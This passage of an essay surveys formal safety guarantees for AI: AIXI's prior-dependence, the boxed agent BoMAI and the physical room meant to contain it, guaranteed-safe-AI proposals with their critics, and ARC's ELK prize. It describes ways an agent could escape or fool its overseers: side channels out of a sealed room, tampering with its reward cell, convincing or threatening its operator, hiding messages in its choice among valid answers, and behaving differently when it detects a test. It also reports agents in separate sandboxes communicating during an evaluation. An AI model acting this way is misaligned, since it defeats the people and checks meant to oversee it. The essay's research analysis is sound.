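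The length of a program depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because someone who uses the same weights to predict a computable sequence of bits makes only a limited number of mistakes, and changing the language alters that limit by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly for as long as it runs.

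They start from an ordinary universal prior ξ and any fixed computable way of behaving, which they call a policy. Then they add an environment that looks exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this state "hell" and give the environment a starting weight of ½, with ε/2 left for ξ. While the agent follows the policy, both make identical predictions, so no observation can ever change their relative weight. Hell after a deviation keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and a deviation can be worth at most

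ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from it.

If ε = 0.1, for instance, AIXI gives hell a probability of 10/11 and expects at most 0.091 if it departs from the policy. Suppose its task is to predict random-looking bits for a reward of 1 each, and the policy gets every third one right. AIXI will keep following the policy for an average reward of 1/3, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. A pure predictor couldn't get stuck like this, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. AIXI sees only the consequences of what it does, and since it never departs from the policy, it never learns whether doing so leads to hell.

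Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property when the class includes all computable environments, even a policy of doing nothing. Any supposedly better rival to a policy must act differently from it in some situation. Some computable environment leads both policies to the first such situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

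Another measure, Legg–Hutter intelligence, averages an agent's reward over all environments using the same kind of weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the weights come from its own prior, but it can score close to the minimum under a different prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both meaningful and independent of the choice of prior, and that AIXI is a "relative theory".

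Leike and Hutter describe the priors in their proofs as unnatural and hope the results will help people find a natural one. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One suggestion is to count a programming language as natural only if it can imitate a reference language with a short extra program. But the language behind the dogmatic prior would pass this test, because it needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 4 bits when ε = 0.1. Someone would also have to choose the reference language.

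AIXI can also escape a bad prior if it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible under any universal prior, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are probably extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of average performance by falling into a trap it can't leave, since even the best policy then gets very little reward.

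### An agent outside its world

AIXI's definition also separates the agent from its environment, so that the two interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. The environment can't read AIXI's reasoning or damage the machine that runs it, because the definition includes no such machine. Leike and Hutter allow the observations to stop in their version, which one could interpret as the agent's death, but they call this mainly a technical device.

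A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts in. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) is about such agents. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. Its actions can change its own memory or program, and it may have to decide whether to build a successor that is harder to understand than itself. AIXI can't represent its own situation exactly. It considers only environments that a program can simulate, but no program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of those environments contains AIXI.

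The boundary also affects what "optimal" means. A machine could run a copy of the agent's program to predict which of two boxes the agent will open, then put a prize in the other. An agent whose choice depends only on its program and its observations would never win, and the other box would have been better whichever one it opened. AIXI's theory avoids this problem by fixing the environment without reference to the agent's program. The attack on Fiat–Shamir similarly used a circuit that computed the challenge meant to test it.

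Researchers had mostly argued informally about how AIXI fails to fit embedded agents. Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, set out to state these failures precisely and prove that they occur in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as part of the sequence, and assess how far other variants have come towards a theory of embedded agents.

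### An agent in a sealed room

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AIXI would eventually seek power over the world for this purpose. They designed an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) to have no such incentive.

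BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends first, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI can influence the outside world only after the door opens, when its rewards for that episode are already fixed, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them.

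BoMAI has to learn this, however, and its observations don't fully settle it. The reward could be whatever the operator enters, or it could be whatever number a certain memory cell in the computer holds. The two hypotheses give the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if the second is right, BoMAI could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the cell. The paper concludes that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave well.

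They deal with this through the prior. Each of BoMAI's models of the world gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model may use during an episode and β is less than 1. With β = ½, ten extra memory cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Memory between episodes is unlimited, so a model can use less memory during an episode by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends and then working out the changes. An agent that plans with such a model sees no benefit in affecting the outside world.

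The theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the reward doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

1. The model that BoMAI considers most probable eventually becomes accurate.
2. If β is small enough, that model very probably ends up using no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model needs.
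3. By assumption, a sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that.

The third assumption is the closest in any of these results to a cryptographic hardness assumption, because it is an unproved belief about the resources a computation needs. It has had far less testing than the assumptions behind Kyber or even SIKE. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten successful programs for simulated control tasks and found that those for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. They present this as preliminary evidence and "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". The pattern supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but the theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must use the extra memory.

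They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over its decisions, and that it consults the mentor less and less. Both theorems require the real environment to be among the models BoMAI considers. To ensure this, its designers would have to include models of something like every computable environment, which makes the algorithm too impractical to use.

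The safety theorem describes only what happens in the long run. It gives no value for β and no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but they acknowledge that this argument is "hand-waving". Even a benign BoMAI could give the operator a convincing but wrong answer, since it earns its reward by convincing the operator. It might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it got a high reward, though the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

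### What a sealed room has to block

The guarantee depends entirely on the room. Cohen and colleagues propose a design that they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the boxes and a metal cage around the outside to block radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure.

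They list the ways information can travel: vibrations in matter, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. Vibrations are the hardest to stop, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. They suggest damping the vibrations in this support and masking the rest with noise, which would limit but not eliminate the information that escapes. They even consider the operator's body as a signal, since it blocks about one of the neutrinos passing through it every few years.

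The BoMAI paper's argument is mainly about what the operator could send out. It pays less attention to the computer, which is in the wall of the inner concrete box, and does not mention how the computer receives electricity. Two decades of work on leakage models had already shown that a computer's power use can reveal what it is computing. But BoMAI would have an incentive to send a signal over the power line only if the signal's effect could return to the room and change the reward before the episode ended.

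An experiment with simple circuits shows how hard it is to list every channel. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. A program generated circuits, measured their output, and combined and altered the best ones. The circuit had to oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing. Stable oscillation almost never appears by chance, so the program also rewarded any strong output, even noise.

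Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some of the circuits that scored well were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating steadily. The signals were stable enough to pass as steady oscillation over the two-thousandths of a second that each test lasted. The metal tracks on the circuit board, which the designers had meant only as wiring, served as an aerial.

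Other circuits depended on equipment that was supposedly irrelevant. One kind worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure it was plugged in, because the instrument provided a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers simulated a typical oscillator, with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, it didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have discovered the radio, because its designers include only the influences they consider relevant.

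The comparison with BoMAI is limited because the evolutionary program could rewire physical hardware and keep whatever scored well, whereas BoMAI can only print text and plans with a model of the world. The radio circuits are therefore not evidence against the theorem about BoMAI's incentives, but they give reason to doubt that a designer can list every path into and out of a room, since trial and error found these paths in a circuit of ten transistors. Isolation has also failed in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that AI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation in July 2026, although they were running in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, 2026).

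### Where the assumptions belong

These objections apply even if the proofs are correct. The assumptions fall under the other five parts of a guarantee, with the agent in the role of the attacker.

| Part | Off-switch game | AIXI | Boxed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security definition | waiting gives the best expected payoff | actions give the best expected reward under the agent's own prior | from some episode on, the agent's model gives it no reason to affect the outside world |
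| Attacker model | the robot has one move and knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't | the agent influences the world only through its official actions | the agent only prints text, and nothing it causes outside returns during the episode |
| Hardness assumption | none | none | accurate models that aren't benign need more memory |
| Parameters | the robot's uncertainty, the human's error rate, the cost of asking | the prior | the memory penalty β and the number of episodes |
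| Fit | the reward formula is right and the human is rational | the agent has unlimited computing power and is not part of the world | nobody has tampered with the computer, and the real world is among the agent's models |

Some entries could be classified differently. A leak in the room is a failure of the attacker model, like Hertzbleed, because the theorem excludes a channel that a real agent may have, but one could equally say that the real room doesn't match the one in the proof. Pareto optimality is more clearly a failed definition, because an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

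Most of the entries under "fit" concern people, programmers' mistakes or the contents of the world, which are harder to test than a cryptographic program. An engineer can measure how often BIKE fails to decrypt, but nobody can measure in advance how often a person will judge an advanced system's proposals correctly, particularly if the system knows things the person doesn't.

### The case for starting with ideal agents

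Cohen and colleagues defend their impractical algorithm by comparing it to minimax, the rule for playing a game perfectly by examining every possible continuation. Nobody can carry out minimax for chess, but it is hard to imagine anyone building the game-playing program AlphaZero without that idea. They argue that "future AI" is too vague to prove anything about, so researchers need a well-defined algorithm. Once practical general intelligence exists, a safe design worked out in advance could quickly become useful.

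The comparison holds better for capability than for safety. A program that approximates minimax usually plays somewhat worse. An approximation of BoMAI could lose its safety property completely, because the proof depends on the exact prior and on a model that eventually becomes accurate. Cohen and colleagues accept that any practical version would need its own analysis.

Exact definitions have also let researchers find out which assumption a result depends on. Carey changed one sign in a reward formula and calculated the loss. Leike and Hutter proved that a property people had cited in AIXI's favour applied to every policy. Negative results like these also carry over to practice more easily than positive ones. A designer can rely on the off-switch theorem only if all its assumptions hold in the real system. Garber and colleagues' counterexample requires much less, because it shows that a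 robot may not always wait even when the human is rational and shares its goals. Anyone who claims that a real system will always defer to people therefore has to give a further reason.

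## Proposals for provably safe AI and how far the example of cryptography applies

Two proposals from 2023 and 2024 aim at guarantees for real AI systems instead of idealised ones. Both put a checker between the AI system and the world that lets an action through only if there is a proof that the action is acceptable, so no one has to prove that a neural network has good goals. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for such a proof to mean much. Researchers also disagree about whether cryptography, which both proposals draw on, is a good guide to making AI safe.

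### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds the guarantee from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI system gave a particular output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

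They compare this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They don't think testing alone can give similar confidence in AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They place a standard set of tests at level 2 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to a model that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics.

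The world model doesn't have to be complete. If designers can't predict something, they can specify a range of possible behaviour and require the proof to cover all of it. Suppose a pedestrian is standing six metres from a car's path, and the model's only assumption about pedestrians is that they move at up to 3 metres per second. The pedestrian needs at least two seconds to reach the path, so a car that can stop in 1.5 seconds is safe whatever the pedestrian does. But the proof doesn't cover someone who sprints at 6 metres per second.

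Designers can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For a controller that acts ten times a second, with ε equal to one in a million, this gives 96.5% for an hour and 42% for a day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period of operation, then verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still adds up over the day unless someone corrects the model in between. They therefore also want a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler, trusted backup when the two disagree. The backup is necessary because some controllers, such as that of a moving car, can't safely be switched off.

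### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building proof checkers into hardware. Powerful chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met agreed safety rules. DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories would also check a proof before acting. This is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. An AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people wrote the checker.

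Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful methods, but think the networks themselves are too messy to verify. They propose extracting each method as ordinary code instead. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which an automated tool analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the method the network had learned. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data.

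"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that proving mathematically that AI systems are safe is the only safe approach if a hostile superintelligence is possible. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. A computer has finitely many states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a capable enough AI system may find it. The argument works for a completely described computer, if we ignore how long the proof might be. For a machine in the physical world, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms don't rule out a violation. The axioms may omit a fact that makes the machine safe, or one that makes it unsafe despite a proof of its safety.

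Tegmark and Omohundro also write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible". But the hardware they propose would rely on digital signatures and similar cryptography, whose security rests on unproved hardness assumptions.

Both proposals address faulty or compromised hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Both papers propose starting with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, proving from physics that each meets its specification, and making each reveal any tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, which they present as an open research problem. Such a device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and delete its keys when they detect an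 intruder.

Even a perfect tamper detector would miss many side-channel attacks. The attackers in *Hertzbleed* sent requests over a network and timed the replies, which would not have set off any of these sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor, as an existing product of the kind they want, but researchers had already extracted secret keys from SGX through a side channel in 2018.

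### Can a proof cover a virus?

Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified part of the system that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the design was free of internal errors. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proof didn't cover the rest.

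Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using their method to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would mean simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

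Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. This is a problem of fit, in the sense used for cryptographic guarantees.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, made a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the biological proposals ask for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He also expects companies that use it instead of generally capable AI to lose to competitors.

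Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be true but not exact. For example, to rule out infection, one could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. Such a cautious model would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her post, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach, which can work with a stated probability of harm and doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

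These replies answer the claim that a proof needs a complete simulation of the body, but they also narrow the guarantee. Ammann's test covers viruses entering cells, but a DNA sequence could also do harm by producing a toxin. Omohundro's proof would be much easier, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

Ammann also accepts other limits. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that science already describes well. It is also meant for AI systems that can't discover new physical principles by computation alone. Accepting this last limit partly concedes an older objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their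 theories.

An AI system could also hide a message in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 solutions all pass the checker, choosing one can convey 10 bits. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give it or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This defence works only for tasks whose solutions can be proved both correct and unique. One commenter asked how much economically valuable work meets that condition, and nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

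Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced and called the programme "vaporware". He complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood areas to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's list of suitable uses largely supports this complaint, although she argues that securing power grids and software would reduce the harm a general AI system could do. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That objection is weaker, because monitoring can show whether the conditions the guarantee depends on still hold.

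### Proofs have improved faster than models

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon find proofs much faster than people, and this has come true. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI systems were proving research-level theorems and checking the proofs in Lean, as they did for the quantum attack on structured lattices.

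The other two components, the world model and the specification, have not kept pace, and someone still has to decide whether they describe the right world and the right goal. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Ammann expects AI to help write models and specifications, and ARIA, a British research agency, has funded projects to test the approach. No published proof yet covers a general-purpose agent in an open-ended environment.

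### Security without an enemy

Tegmark and Omohundro call for a "security mindset", a phrase that the security expert Bruce Schneier made popular. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he thinks AI designers need one in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His argument runs roughly as follows:

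1. A complex system has some states in which it does things its designers never intended.
2. Accidents almost never reach the rarest of these states. A one-kilobyte input has about 10^2400 possible values. If 10^100 of them cause trouble, random inputs won't hit one before the end of the universe.
3. A process that selects for a particular outcome can find such states whenever they help to produce it.
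4. A powerful AI system is a process of this kind, because it searches for plans that score well.

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should remove assumptions instead of blocking the attacks they happen to think of. For example, a system that stores only a hash of each password stays fairly safe even if someone reads the password file. If a programmer instead encrypts the passwords and hides both the file and the key, adding more hidden keys helps little, because an attacker who finds a way to read the disk will probably get them all.

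He also recommends writing down why a system is safe in purely factual terms. For example, a designer could replace the vague claim "nobody can guess the password" with the claims that each password has 50 bits of entropy (as many equally likely values as 50 coin flips), that the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, and that an attacker can keep up at most 300,000 connections for a month. This allows about 8 × 10^11 guesses at roughly 10^15 passwords, so the attacker succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. Someone can check each of these assumptions. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies the argument to systems so new that their designers can't look up established good practice.

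Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of AI alignment, sees cryptography as a precedent for such a theory. The argument starts from the vagueness of words like "goal" and "understanding". Petillo writes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that without precision "disagreements become a clash of intuitions". Cryptography once had a similar problem. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has described its early method as telling a story about how someone might learn your secret. Exact definitions of security later let researchers prove theorems and test the remaining assumptions by attacking them. If alignment can develop in the same way, finding good definitions is urgent.

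This precedent shows that a field can make the change, but not how long it will take or whether "aligned" can be defined as usefully as "unforgeable". When Christiano made the comparison, a reader asked why it didn't make him much more pessimistic. Kosoy published two further papers in 2025, including *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. With infra-Bayesian methods, an agent's model can allow a set of probability distributions instead of one, and Ammann suggests these methods for world models that must be true but need not be exact.

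Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with security is misleading. He argues that intuitions from one field help in another only if the two behave alike, and that machine learning and security engineering do not. A language model often still works after researchers swap neighbouring layers or add together the changes from separate training runs, whereas reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

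Pope's second argument is that nobody is trying to defeat the training process. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks ends up blocking almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The training algorithm doesn't adapt in this way, so a method that produces good values 99% of the time will keep doing so. A badly trained AI system might become an enemy, but it can't go back and sabotage the research that produced it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but he thinks a system with good values would try to avoid inputs that might corrupt it, as people avoid being tortured into acting against their morals.

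Pope's first argument mostly concerns accidents. Networks tolerate many arbitrary changes, but tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make them mislabel it. This is the contrast between Yudkowsky's second and third premises. Pope's second argument is better. Ordinary training doesn't adapt to a researcher's defences, so a method that works should keep working under the same conditions.

But selection can find a designer's mistakes without any hostility, as it did when a program evolved a radio instead of an oscillator. Pope's own advice for avoiding bad habits is not to reward an AI system for bad actions, which works only if the people or programs giving the rewards can recognise a bad action. The lesson from security therefore applies wherever something searches hard for a high score on an imperfect measure of what people want. It applies more strongly when the searcher is an agent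 that can work out how its overseers check it.

### What cryptographers have that agent theorists lack

Cryptographers agree on what counts as a break. For example, an attacker who forges a signature on a new message by any method has broken the signature scheme. For agents, people have comparable definitions only for narrow properties, such as a machine making nothing outside an approved list. Robustness certificates also have an exact definition, but it doesn't capture what people mean by a correct answer. Cryptographers can choose an incomplete definition too, as they did for WPA2, but after the attack they could state the missing condition in one sentence, which nobody can do for "harm".

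The security of a cryptographic system also depends on keeping a short random key secret. The designer can publish everything else, count the guesses an attacker would need (up to 2^128 for a 128-bit key), and replace the key if it leaks. An agent's good behaviour depends instead on billions of numbers set by training, and there is no similar way to calculate how hard it would be to find a situation in which the agent behaves badly.

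Outsiders were able to break Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK because the specifications were public. Theories of agents are equally public, but companies usually keep the details of their strongest AI systems private. Publishing a network's weights would help, but outsiders would still lack a readable account of what the network does.

Many attacks on cryptography can be confirmed by running them, and so can some attacks on AI. If a user gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions, the output is enough to show that the safeguard failed. Counterexamples to theorems about agents are also easy to check, often with simple arithmetic. The failures that worry Yudkowsky are harder to test for, because they might appear only when a system is capable enough to do serious damage or detects that it is unobserved. Testing for them could be dangerous, and a good result might mean only that the system had detected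 the test. Cryptographers faced a milder version of this problem with the attack on seven-round AES, which nobody could run.

In a discussion titled *Show me what you've broken*, participants debated whether alignment researchers should first have to prove themselves by breaking things. One thought this made sense for ciphers, where the best evidence of security is usually that nobody has broken them, but hoped that theorists could say much more about alignment. Another replied that computer security and cryptography both begin with learning how to break systems. The history of provable security supports the second view, since even schemes with proofs needed people to attack them.

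### A prize for reading an AI system's knowledge

The nearest thing to a cryptanalysis contest in alignment theory was a prize that ARC ran in early 2022 on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the people watching will see nothing wrong, but the system's internal model may include the theft. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report the theft.

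People can grade the system's answers only in cases they understand. A system that reports what it knows would therefore get the same good grades as one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when that person is deceived, which is when the answer matters most.

ARC tested proposals in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder describes a training method, and the breaker tries to describe a consistent scenario for the world and the AI system in which the method produces the wrong kind of answers. The scenario only has to be possible, not likely. This resembles a security definition in cryptography, under which any successful attacker counts, however strange.

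ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising proposal and received 197 proposals in about six weeks. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None solved the problem. ARC could still defeat many of the ideas it paid for, but it rewarded them because they had got past earlier counterexamples or suggested a new approach.

One natural idea was to penalise complicated ways of answering, in the hope that reporting the truth is simpler than simulating a person. ARC had already rejected this idea in its own report. It fails if a system's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person. Several entrants proposed rewarding answers that are useful to a second AI system, since the truth contains information that a deceived person lacks. But the first system could give the answers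 a deceived person would expect and hide the extra information in their wording. Ammann's demand for unique solutions is meant to prevent systems from hiding information in this way.

Like NIST, ARC paid attention to failed designs, but its contest was much shorter than NIST's, and its own staff did most of the official breaking. The counterexamples were stories, so nobody could settle a disagreement about one by running a program, the way cryptographers did with the attack on HAWK.

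Later prizes moved away from this format. The AI Alignment Awards, announced in November 2022, invited essays on two problems, one of which was how to design an AI system that lets people shut it down. Judges assessed the essays without public rounds of attack. In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for solving either of two mathematical questions about filling in missing entries of a matrix. It would accept an efficient algorithm or a proof, based on a published hardness assumption, that none exists. Mathematicians can check either answer, but the questions cover only a small technical part of ARC's research and don't define what it would mean for an AI system to be safe.
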